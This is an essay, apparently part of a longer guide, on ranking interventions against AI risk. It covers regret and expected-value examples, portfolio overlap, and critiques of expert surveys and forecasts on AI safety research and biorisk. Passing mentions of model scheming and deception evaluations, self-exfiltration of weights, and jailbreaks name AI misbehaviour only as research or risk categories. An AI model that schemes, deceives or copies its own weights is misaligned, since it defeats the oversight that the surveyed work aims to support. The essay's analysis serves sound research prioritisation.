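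The speed of AI progress is an obvious case. Suppose a government can afford only one of three measures, and their benefits depend on whether progress is slow or rapid. The figures are losses avoided, in billions of dollars.

| Measure | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Largest regret | Expected value, 20% chance of rapid | Expected value, 50% chance of rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
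| Q | 2 | 12 | 6 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| R | 8 | 1 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Regret is the gap between what a measure achieves in a given future and what the best measure would have achieved there. If progress is slow, the best measure is R, which scores 8, while P scores 6 and so has a regret of 2. If progress is rapid, the best measure is Q, which scores 12, while P scores 7 and so has a regret of 5. The minimax regret rule uses no probabilities and selects the measure whose largest regret is smallest, which here is P.

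Which intervention has the highest expected value depends on the chance of rapid progress. R is best below 25%, P from there to about 44%, and Q above that. Advisers who put the chance at 30% and 40% can therefore agree on P without settling their disagreement, but if they put it at 20% and 50%, one would choose R and the other Q.

A serious weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the result even if that option isn't chosen. For example, a fourth measure might avoid 1 if progress is slow and 14 if it is rapid. With it included, the largest regrets are 7 for P, 6 for Q, 13 for R and 7 for the fourth measure, so Q now ranks first even though nothing about P or Q has changed. The rule also gives a future with a 1% chance as much influence as one with a 99% chance, so the choice of which futures to include can decide the result.

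Robust decision making is a longer process, designed for problems with many uncertainties. Analysts first agree with the decision-makers on a goal, a set of candidate plans and a model of how those plans would work. They then run each plan through the model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions about, say, the speed of AI progress, the cost of compliance and the skill of attackers. Next they look for the combinations of assumptions under which a plan misses the goal. Finally they change the plan to handle those conditions, perhaps by adding a fallback, and test it again.

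In the small example, only P would meet a government's goal of avoiding at least $5bn of loss in either future. The government might also learn that Q fails under slow progress and look for a cheaper version that wastes less if the danger arrives late. The process still relies on judgement, because a goal of $7bn would rule out all three measures and the results can't include a failure that nobody thought to model.

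### What it is worth to find out first

The government could pay for research before it chooses. The value of information is how much better it can expect to do by learning something first. At a 50% chance of rapid progress, its best choice without research is Q, worth $7bn. If it knew how fast progress would be, it would choose R for slow progress and Q for rapid progress, which would be worth $10bn on average. Knowing this in advance is therefore worth $3bn. At a 20% chance of rapid progress, the same knowledge is worth $2.2bn ($8.8bn against $6.6bn).

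These figures are upper limits because real research can be wrong. Suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether progress will be rapid or slow, and the government starts from a 50% chance of rapid progress. If the study predicts rapid progress, that chance rises to 80% and Q avoids an expected $10bn. If it predicts slow progress, the chance falls to 20% and R avoids an expected $6.6bn. The average is $8.3bn, so the study is worth $1.3bn before subtracting its cost. It would not be worthwhile if the government lost $2bn of protection while waiting for it.

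Research has no value for this decision if every plausible answer leads to the same choice. A funder can check this before commissioning a study by asking which results would change its choice. The UK government recommends research, pilot studies and evaluations of past interventions to make uncertain estimates more reliable. If a funder is choosing between two measures that depend on the same forecast, such as P and Q, it may be worth studying the forecast before studying either measure further.

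### How the value of resilience depends on the risk

Resilience is a society's ability to withstand a failure and recover from it. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience becomes more valuable as AI risks become more severe, affect whole systems and spread more easily. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that parts of a complex system can fail together in ways nobody foresaw. If the parts are also tightly connected, the damage spreads before anyone understands it. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents more common, so he thinks prevention alone will not be enough.

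Jackson describes four futures in which AI brings large benefits, but the cost of accidents, misuse and disruption ranges from small to far larger than the benefits. He compares a country that gets advanced AI first with one that gets it later but has 5% lower costs from incidents. In the two middle futures, the second country eventually comes out ahead. His charts are illustrations, not based on data, but the mechanism is easy to reproduce. Suppose AI is worth $100bn a year to each country, and the later adopter starts five years after the first.

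| Yearly cost of incidents | Net gain, first country | Net gain, later country | Years for the later country to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $90bn | $90.5bn | 900 |
| $90bn | $10bn | $14.5bn | 11 |
| $102bn | −$2bn | $3.1bn | Already ahead |

The same 5% reduction saves $0.5bn a year in the first row, $4.5bn in the second and $5.1bn in the third. A resilience programme costing $2bn a year would be worth funding only in the second and third cases.

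How easily failures spread also matters because companies can't prevent every failure that reaches them. A company can prevent some accidents by limiting what its own AI agents are allowed to do, but it can't stop a supplier's agent from placing thousands of mistaken orders. It can still limit how many orders it accepts in an hour, disconnect the supplier or return to manual work. Like backup power, these measures help whatever the cause. Jackson considers this useful when nobody yet knows whether an incident came from a criminal, a hostile state or a faulty agent.

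Risks that spread between companies also weaken each company's incentive to pay for protection. A company may decide that spending is pointless if it will suffer from other companies' failures anyway. Jackson calls this a weakest-link problem and suggests that businesses cooperate or that governments take the lead. The measures most valuable to society may therefore be ones that no single company would buy.

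Jackson says he is not arguing against prevention, and his paper doesn't support ranking resilience above it. He does not estimate what it would take to reduce costs by 5%, or say which measures would do it. In the earlier example, resilience looks most like Q, since it helps mainly if things go badly. Measures that also work against other threats, such as defences against both AI-assisted biological attacks and natural diseases, are closer to P.

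### Why the best set may not be the top of the list

Most funders choose several interventions, and the value of such a portfolio can differ greatly from the sum of its parts. For example, two measures might each stop 60% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the second stops 60% of the 40% that get past the first, and together they stop 84%. If they fail on the same attacks, the second adds nothing to the first's 60%.

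In the second case, a weaker measure can be the better one to combine with the first. An independent measure that stops 40% of attacks would stop 40% of those that get past the first, bringing the total stopped to 76%. A ranked list would put this measure third, so a funder who chose the top two would leave it out.

| First measure | Second measure | Attacks stopped together |
|---|---|---|
| Stops 60% | Stops 60%, independent failures | 84% |
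| Stops 60% | Stops 60%, fails on the same attacks | 60% |
| Stops 60% | Stops 40%, independent failures | 76% |

Most real pairs of measures fall between full independence and complete overlap. The useful figure is the second measure's success rate against attacks that get past the first. If that rate is below 40%, the independent measure that stops 40% of attacks is the better choice, however well the other performs when tested alone. Testers can estimate the rate by collecting attacks that defeat the first measure and trying them on each candidate.

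Measures are likely to overlap when they share a component or an assumption. Two filters built on the same language model may both miss an unusually phrased request, and an attacker who finds a gap will keep using it. Combining a filter with a limit on what an AI agent can access is more promising, because tricking the filter doesn't remove the limit. But adding layers doesn't always improve safety. Perrow, whom Jackson quotes, warned that an extra alarm or fire suppressor might allow new and unexpected combinations of failures.

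Other measures are worth more together than apart. Suppose a DNA screening tool avoids only $5m of loss on its own, because few suppliers use it. A law requiring suppliers to screen avoids nothing without a tool, but the two together avoid $50m. Both would rank low if scored separately. There is also no obvious way to divide the $50m between them. Dropping the law loses $45m and dropping the tool loses $50m, so crediting each with the loss from its removal gives a total of $95m, almost twice what they achieve together. The 2026 edition of the British appraisal manual, quoted in Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, states that dividing the social value of a whole portfolio among its projects is not meaningful.

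Choosing a set of interventions under a fixed budget is a knapsack problem. Buying in order of benefit per dollar failed in the earlier example with a $250m budget and all-or-nothing measures, and the Government Analysis Function notes that this method finds the best set only if a purchase uses up the budget exactly. Software can search for better combinations and follow rules such as "never buy the law without the tool", but someone has to supply those rules.

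For a short list, a funder could compare every possible set of measures. Ten measures can form 1,024 sets, which a computer can check instantly, but estimating how each set would perform is much harder. A practical compromise is to choose the best measure or pair first, re-estimate what each remaining measure would add, and repeat. Funders should consider pairs from the start because a method that adds one measure at a time could reject both the tool and the law.

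### Order, lead time and reversibility

A good set of interventions can still fail if they are introduced in the wrong order. Suppliers can't comply with a screening law until a screening tool exists, and the UK government warns officials that a delay in one project can hold up others that depend on it. Some measures should come early because they improve later choices. An incident-reporting system might prevent little loss in its first year, but its reports could show whether hospitals or banks need the next safeguard more.

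Lead time, the wait before a measure starts to work, can reverse a ranking. For example, one measure might take a year to set up and then avoid $300m of harm a year, while another takes four years and then avoids $500m a year. After six years the quick measure has avoided $1.5bn and the slow one $1bn. After ten years the slow measure is ahead, with $3bn avoided against $2.7bn. The totals are equal at eight and a half years, so a funder who expects the danger to peak within five years should prefer the quick measure.

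Discounting further favours quick measures. The UK government reduces the value of most future benefits by 3.5% a year, so £1,000 of benefit arriving in five years counts as £842 today. For effects on life and health, it uses a rate of 1.5%. However, a long lead time is also a reason to start early. If a country needs both a quick measure and a slow one, and can pay for both, it should start the slow one now, even if the quick one ranks higher.

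Reversibility matters most when a funder expects to learn more. Suppose the government in the example of P, Q and R could start with R and switch to Q if progress turned out to be rapid. Because of the delay, switching would avoid $8bn instead of Q's full $12bn. The government would avoid $8bn in either future, which is more than the $7bn expected from Q at a 50% chance of rapid progress. Its largest regret would be $4bn, which is lower than P's. Pilots and phased rollouts, which the UK government lists as options, make such switches easier by committing less money at first.

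The calculation depends on being able to switch in time. Nobody can recall every copy of a model once a developer has published it for anyone to copy, and after a catastrophe in the first months, changing course would protect nothing. In such cases, an early restriction that a government can later lift may be better than waiting for evidence, even if the restriction turns out to be unnecessary. But measures that are easy to reverse can also be weaker. Companies that expect a government to repeal a screening law within two years may put off buying the screening equipment, and the law will then look less effective than a permanent one would have been.

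## Surveys in which experts rate research areas and risks

Every method described so far needs an estimate of how well a measure would work. Few measures against harm from AI have a long enough record to base one on, so funders and governments often turn to expert opinion. How useful the answers are depends on what the experts are asked, because they may think a practice sensible, a field of research promising or a risk severe without having a view on how much harm a given measure would prevent for its cost.

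### Why agreement does not produce a ranking

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey on how companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should behave. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. The survey went to 92 specialists, mainly from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. They rated how far they agreed that the companies should adopt each of 50 practices, such as letting outside auditors examine a model.

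On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each practice and 4.6% disagreed. A majority supported 49 of the 50 practices. Seven tied for the highest support, at 98%, including third-party audits, tests for dangerous capabilities and risk assessments before release. That result would not help a regulator who could pursue only two of the seven choose between them. The average scores distinguish the practices a little better, but the five highest are all between 1.8 and 1.9 on a scale from −2 to 2.

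Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised the level of agreement. It is easy to support audits in general without settling who does them, what access the auditors get and what happens after a bad result. Respondents could also back one practice without giving up any support for another. Someone who strongly agrees with both audits and background checks for senior staff might still want to spend nine times as much on audits. The survey suited its purpose of finding practices with enough support to become standards, but ranking them would have required respondents to choose between them.

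### Rating research areas by importance and tractability

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), conducted for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, addressed a funder's question more directly. It listed 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure. Of the 515 researchers invited, most of whom had written papers on those topics, 53 rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the categories that matched their expertise and could skip any area they didn't know.

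For each area, they marked their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

- **Importance:** "resolving the core challenges of this sub-area" and putting the solutions into use "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10bn of economic damage.
- **Tractability:** "an additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years" would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on the area's problems.

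O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score they call "promise", with a maximum of 25. They left out 29 of the 105 areas because these had fewer than three ratings on at least one question. The table shows the top five. A range in the last column means more people answered one question than the other.

| Research area | Promise | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
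| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 21.25 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3–4 |
| CBRN evaluations | 20.22 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| Evaluations of deception, scheming, persuasion and situational awareness | 20.19 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of LLM agents | 19.70 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Cyber evaluations | 19.13 | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 |

Researchers who study emergence try to forecast which new abilities will appear as developers build larger models. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Evaluations test whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make weapons of these kinds. LLM agents are AI agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

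The promise score resembles the product of importance, tractability and neglectedness. Because the second statement concerns an additional $10m, it covers both tractability and neglectedness. A crowded field should score lower if its next $10m would add little. The ratings measure strength of agreement rather than amount of good, so the scores don't rank areas by value for money, even though every area has the same budget. For example, an area that would prevent a few hundred deaths and one that would prevent millions can both score 5 for importance.

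O'Brien and colleagues name 15 areas as the most promising, nine of which concern evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm. Theories of how neural networks learn ranked last. The researchers advise funders with less than $10m to support independent tests for dangerous capabilities, tools for overseeing AI systems, and test environments for groups of interacting agents.

The wording of the questions may have favoured these areas. The tractability statement specified measurable advances, and progress on a test is usually easier to measure than progress on a theory. When rating importance, experts also had to assume that people would put the solutions into use. A test that reveals a dangerous capability prevents harm only if a developer or regulator acts on the result, so for evaluations the experts were assuming perhaps the most doubtful step. Unlike the basic measure of value, the promise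 score has no separate term for the chance that an intervention goes ahead.

### Areas that need more than $10m

O'Brien and colleagues also identified eight areas that experts considered important but hard to advance with $10m in two years.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 6–7 |
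| Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3–4 |
| Preventing model self-exfiltration | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Confidential computing and environment isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 4 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |

Most of these are security engineering problems. Several concern a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's controls. Self-exfiltration means a model copies its own weights to an outside computer or leaks information about them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, coordinated security programmes lasting two to five years, and suggest that governments are best placed to fund them.

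A low tractability rating at one budget doesn't show what a larger budget would achieve. Suppose $10m spent on cyber evaluations would avoid $20m of loss, while $10m spent on access control would avoid nothing, because the security system would be too incomplete to stop anyone. If $200m would complete the system and avoid $600m of loss, access control would return $3 per dollar. A funder with $10m should choose the evaluations, but one with $200m should choose access control, even if evaluations still returned $2 per dollar at that scale.

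Research on how language models reason is on both lists. It ranks 12th for promise but is also one of the eight areas considered too hard for $10m. O'Brien and colleagues say an area had to average at least 4 on both ratings to enter their top 15. However, this one averaged 3.5 for tractability, and another area in the 15 also misses the cutoff. A funder using the list should therefore look at the two ratings separately.

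### How far a single rating can move the list

Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, its promise score would have been 19.83 instead of 21.25, and it would have ranked third. If that person had given it a 3, it would have ranked sixth.

The order is unreliable even for areas with a few more raters. Nine experts rated the oversight of AI agents, which is among the five areas where respondents agreed most closely. If these nine were a random sample of experts, the spread of their ratings would imply a margin of error of nearly three points either side of the area's promise score of 19.70. That range, about 17 to 22.5, includes the score of every area in the top 15.

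Comparisons between areas are weaker still because different people rated different areas. All the scored areas on interactions between AI agents came in the top 30, which O'Brien and colleagues interpret as a sign of growing concern. But no more than seven people rated any of these areas, and largely the same people may have rated them all, so a few generous raters could have raised the whole category. It would help to have every respondent also rate one common area. If one group averaged 4.5 for it and another 3.5, analysts would know to compare the two groups' other ratings cautiously.

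An average rating can also obscure disagreement among experts. Twelve experts rated the importance of designing AI systems so that their safety can be proved mathematically, and their average rating was 3.92. The ratings vary so widely that at least one expert must have chosen "strongly disagree" and another "strongly agree". The area ranked 45th, which is far too low if its supporters are right. Learning why the experts disagree could help a funder more than another dozen ratings.

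Another 29 areas have no score because too few people rated them, so a funder should not treat them as low priorities. The 29 include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as safety research on robots and other systems that aren't language models. One of the 29 is research on preventing AI from concentrating power.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They had hoped for more responses, describe the results as directional, and ask readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many. Because the responses were anonymous, they couldn't check whether experts favoured their own fields. They add that the $10m budget and two-year limit put long-term work at a disadvantage.

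They are more confident in their finding that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. They call this a strong signal to funders that good opportunities exist. However, respondents chose categories that matched their own expertise, and people seldom specialise in a subject they consider both unimportant and hopeless.

### Rating the risks themselves

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports on a Delphi study with a larger panel of 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025, and the researchers published the results in June 2026. The panel rated 24 risks over a five-year horizon, and each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about.

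For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The scale described every level for ten kinds of harm, including these two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1m |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1m–$100m |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100m–$10bn |
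| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100bn or more |

Dividing points among severity levels lets experts express uncertainty that a single rating would hide. But the levels are hard to compare across kinds of harm. The catastrophic level starts at a million deaths or $100bn, which is $100,000 per death, so an expert thinking about money may place a harm there much sooner than one thinking about lives. The level also includes permanent authoritarian rule, which the researchers suggest might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. A loss of $50bn fits no level, because the researchers raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot test and left a gap below it.

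The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if nobody adds new safeguards.

| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
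| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Competitive dynamics" is the risk that companies or states racing each other release unsafe systems. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers harm that people cause deliberately with AI, while "dangerous capabilities" also includes harm from accidents and from AI systems that pursue unintended goals. The researchers accept that the last two categories overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong to either. An analyst valuing a measure against such weapons should therefore count its benefit only once.

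The order of the five risks is uncertain. Only 0.05 points separate the first from the last, and power centralisation moves above competitive dynamics if the risks are ranked by chance of catastrophe. The ratings also give little basis for focusing on only a few risks, since 18 of the 24 are rated as having at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Adding these chances together would exaggerate the total danger, because one event could count under several risks.

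The researchers also asked all the experts to pick up to three risks that concerned them most, whether or not they had claimed expertise in those risks. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but 20th by severity. Some of the difference may come from experts judging risks outside their own fields, and some from concerns that the severity scale doesn't capture.

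### Where harm would fall and who should act

The panel also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors are to each risk. It rated information, finance and national security the most vulnerable overall. The information sector, which includes broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, was especially vulnerable to disinformation and loss of privacy. For national security the main concerns were weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities, and for finance they were fraud, insecure AI systems and system failures. Health care also scored high for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance. Hotels and restaurants, farming and manufacturing, and the arts scored lower.

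MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, concludes that many sectors face overlapping risks. This somewhat supports cross-sector interventions such as shared incident reporting, but it doesn't show that they are better value than system-specific ones. The cheapest protections may already be in place in a vulnerable sector but missing from a less vulnerable one. Some categories are also too broad to guide spending. For example, electricity companies are grouped with shops, warehouses and transport, so a government can't use that rating to judge how much attention the power grid needs.

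Experts rated users of AI and people affected by its decisions as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but gave affected people only minimal to moderate responsibility for addressing most of them. They rated responsibility highest for developers of general-purpose AI and for governments, regulators and standards bodies (which the study calls "governance actors"). One expert compared developers to social media platforms, arguing that although individuals share false claims, the platform is the best place to intervene.

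These ratings are a weak guide to where an intervention would work best, because they combine obligation, capability and causal influence into a single rating of responsibility. Capability and influence affect how much an actor could achieve, but obligation is a moral judgement. An expert might hold developers primarily responsible for AI fraud because they profit from the technology, even if banks could prevent more of it per dollar. The researchers accept that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so more data would not settle it.

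The MIT study does offer an argument for regulation. A developer that slows down to make its system safer bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to the public, so voluntary action is likely to fall short. MIT therefore lists enforceable rules and international coordination among the study's implications. The argument is plausible, but it rests more on economic reasoning than on the ratings. The experts did not compare licensing laws, compulsory insurance and voluntary standards with one another.

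### What the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario shows

Experts estimated the severity of each risk in two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices without adding measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". For every risk, average severity was 0.36 to 0.53 points lower in the second scenario, on the five-point scale. The estimated chance of catastrophe also fell, including for these four risks. The last two columns are approximate because the study rounds the figures for the second scenario.

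| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall in percentage points | Share of the chance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 45% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 40% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 60% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%. Experts said some risks persisted because safeguards in a model would not remove their causes. For example, the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to gain wealth and power from it.

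MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart, ranks the risks by how much the mitigations lower their average severity. The top-ranked risks are not necessarily the best places to spend money. The chance of catastrophe fell most for some of the most dangerous risks, and the researchers give three possible reasons. Mitigations may work better against these risks, work on them may already be under way, or their high starting figures may have had more room to fall. It isn't possible to tell from the study which explanation is right.

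A more serious problem is that the researchers didn't specify the mitigations. They deliberately kept the description short, because a detail such as a share of national income might have swayed the answers without meaning much to the experts. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. Suppose one expert imagines compulsory licensing of powerful models and lowers their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 8%, while another imagines voluntary testing and lowers theirs from 20% to 16%. The average is 12%, the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities, but neither expert gave that estimate for any policy.

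Even if everyone had imagined the same policies, the result would apply only to the whole set. Cutting the chance of a $100bn catastrophe from 21.5% to 12% would avoid an expected $9.5bn over the five years. If the set contained three measures, one might account for nearly all of that benefit, or each might depend on the other two. The scenario also gives no price for the efforts and describes them as cost-effective, so a funder can't use the result as evidence that they are worth their cost.

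Another reason for doubt is that average severity fell by similar amounts for all 24 risks. The largest fall exceeds the smallest by only 0.17 points, even though the risks include toxic content, environmental harm and AI-designed weapons, which call for quite different measures. Experts may have assumed that sensible efforts reduce the severity of any risk by about half a level. The study can't confirm this, but the possibility is a reason not to read much into small differences between the falls.

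The researchers acknowledge that they did not ask which mitigations would work, what they would cost or how tractable each risk is, and they describe their priorities as based on perceived danger. They propose a separate Delphi study in which experts would rate mitigations for effectiveness and tractability.

### How the choice of experts affects the result

Any such study would also have to decide whom to ask, which could affect the results. In Schuett and colleagues' survey, AI company staff rated the practices 1.54 on average and academics rated them 1.16. Company staff also rated scrutiny of one company by another (1.2) above notifying a government before releasing a powerful model (0.5), while academics rated notification higher (1.5 against 0.3). With 25 company staff and 13 academics, the differences on individual practices were not statistically significant and may be due to chance.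 If they are real, a survey's organisers could change the order by inviting more of one group.

The Delphi panel was larger, but its members partly selected themselves. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through other participants' nominations, and 163 of those completed the survey. They also recruited through professional networks and a self-nomination form. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried about it than the average specialist. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, so the panel may also have missed risks and remedies that matter more elsewhere.

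Asking only people who know a subject has a similar effect. It keeps out uninformed guesses, but people who study a risk are likely to think it matters. This probably raises some risks' ratings more than others, because the panels differ in size and outlook, and so it could change the order of the risks. The smallest panel in the study was the 34 experts who claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 for a lack of transparency in AI systems. The finding that environmental harm still has a 12% chance of catastrophe despite mitigations comes from those 34 experts.

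The 95% intervals show how much the average might vary if the researchers drew more experts from the same pool, but they don't account for selection bias. With twice as many worried volunteers, the interval would be narrower and the average could still be too high.

The researchers acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher chances than superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy) do. They say their panel's estimates are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. Even so, the true chance of an outcome could be 2% where the panel estimated 20%. An error of that size could change a decision about spending even if it didn't change the order of the risks, because a measure that cut the risk by a given share would prevent only a tenth as much expected loss for the same cost.

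### What Delphi rounds can correct

In the second round, experts saw charts of everyone's earlier ratings and anonymous comments, and could change their answers. The third round repeated this with the new results. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the comments can expose misunderstandings. Suppose seven experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, while three misread the definition and say 50%. The average is 22%. If the three notice their mistake after reading the comments and change their answers to 10%, the average falls to 10%.

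Comments can also reveal a fault in the question. One expert asked whether the harm from biased AI meant all the harm it does or only the extra harm compared with a world without AI. If AI lending software replaced equally biased bank staff, for example, it would cause a lot of harm but no extra harm. Other comments showed that experts didn't know how to apply the severity scale to the welfare of AI systems, so the researchers left those ratings out of their main charts.

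More rounds don't help when the whole panel makes the same mistake. If all ten experts in the example overestimated the danger, their comments would reinforce the error, and their agreement would make it look more reliable. More rounds also can't supply missing evidence. The panel disagreed most about risks with no past cases to learn from, such as AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human values. The survey also filled in each expert's earlier answers to save time, which may have encouraged some to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 58 did not complete all three rounds.

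Repeated rounds would be more useful for ranking interventions if the questions were more specific. Instead of rating "DNA screening" from 1 to 5, experts could estimate how much a law covering every supplier, at a stated cost, would reduce deaths from engineered diseases by 2030. They could also divide a fixed budget among the measures, so that they couldn't support everything. Schuett and colleagues suggest inviting people from safety engineering and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These people may know less about AI but more about which inspections and reporting systems have worked elsewhere.

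Detailed questions take time, however. The Delphi researchers kept their categories broad because finer ones would have overburdened experts over three rounds, even though there were only 24 risks to cover. Nobody could answer detailed questions about all 831 mitigations in Saeri and colleagues' database. In a first round, experts could give quick ratings, and the organisers could keep any mitigation that a sizeable minority rated highly, even if its average was low. In later rounds, experts could examine about 20 mitigations closely, including those on which they disagree most.

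## Forecasts of how much safeguards would lower a risk

If a forecasting question names a harm, a date and a safeguard, a reliable answer can show how many deaths a law would prevent, which ratings from 1 to 5 can't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, reports answers to such questions about epidemics.

### Two safeguards against human-caused epidemics

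The institute, which studies how well people predict events, recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do. For some of these assumptions, they also estimated the chance with safeguards in place.

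| Assumption | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with model safeguards and compulsory screening | 0.4% |

The model safeguards would keep the weights of the most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. The screening rule would require suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA in major economies to check their customers and look for suspicious orders.

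Together, the measures lower the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points, from 1.25% to 0.4%. That removes 68% of the risk, and about 89% of the 0.95 points that AI had added. Every epidemic covered by the question kills more than 100,000 people, so the measures would avoid at least 850 expected deaths a year. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths for an epidemic started by a lone attacker. If the epidemics in the survey were that large, the same fall in risk would avoid about 21,000 expected deaths a year.

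These forecast benefits assume that AI lets half of non-experts synthesise influenza. Suppose a funder thinks this has a 10% chance of happening, and that the measures would prevent 100 expected deaths a year if it doesn't. The expected benefit is then 175 deaths avoided a year (10% × 850 + 90% × 100), about a fifth of the 850 forecast.

The forecast of 0.4% assumes a package of measures, as does the Delphi panel's "pragmatic mitigations" scenario. Either screening or the model safeguards could account for most of the fall.

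The split matters because the parts face different opposition. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a June 2026 letter calling for a screening law, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an announcement by one of the letter's organisers. Keeping weights private would disadvantage everyone who benefits from freely available models. A legislature may therefore have to decide on screening alone, and the 0.4% figure doesn't apply to that decision.

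### Why the difference between two medians is approximate

The 0.85-point fall is the difference between two medians, which may not equal the fall that the median expert expects. An example with three invented experts shows how much the two figures can differ.

| | Risk without the measures | Risk with the measures | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| Expert 2 | 1.25% | 0.3% | 0.95 |
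| Expert 3 | 5% | 4.9% | 0.1 |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.1 |

The two median risks are the same as in the study and differ by 0.85 points. But two of the three experts think the measures would achieve almost nothing, so the median fall is only 0.1 points. The average fall is 0.38 points, and a funder who trusts all three experts equally should use that figure to estimate expected deaths. Analysts should therefore calculate each expert's expected fall before combining the answers. The figure of 850 deaths gives the rough scale of the benefit but is too imprecise to rank two measures of similar value.

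### Checking the forecasters against events

An epidemic with a forecast yearly chance of 0.3% will probably not happen in 2028 whether or not the forecast is right, so that year's outcome will do little to test it. One of the study's assumptions, that AI would match the top team on the Virology Capabilities Test, has already come true. The test is a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach this level only after 2030, but by April 2025 the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while individual virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

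In principle, this should have changed the risk estimates. A forecaster's overall estimate has to equal the average of their conditional estimates, weighted by how likely they think each condition is. Someone who gave 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matched the team can't have put the chance of a match above 20%, because 20% × 1.5% equals 0.3%. Once AI did match the team, they should have raised their estimate to 1.5%, unless they had learned something else that changed their mind.

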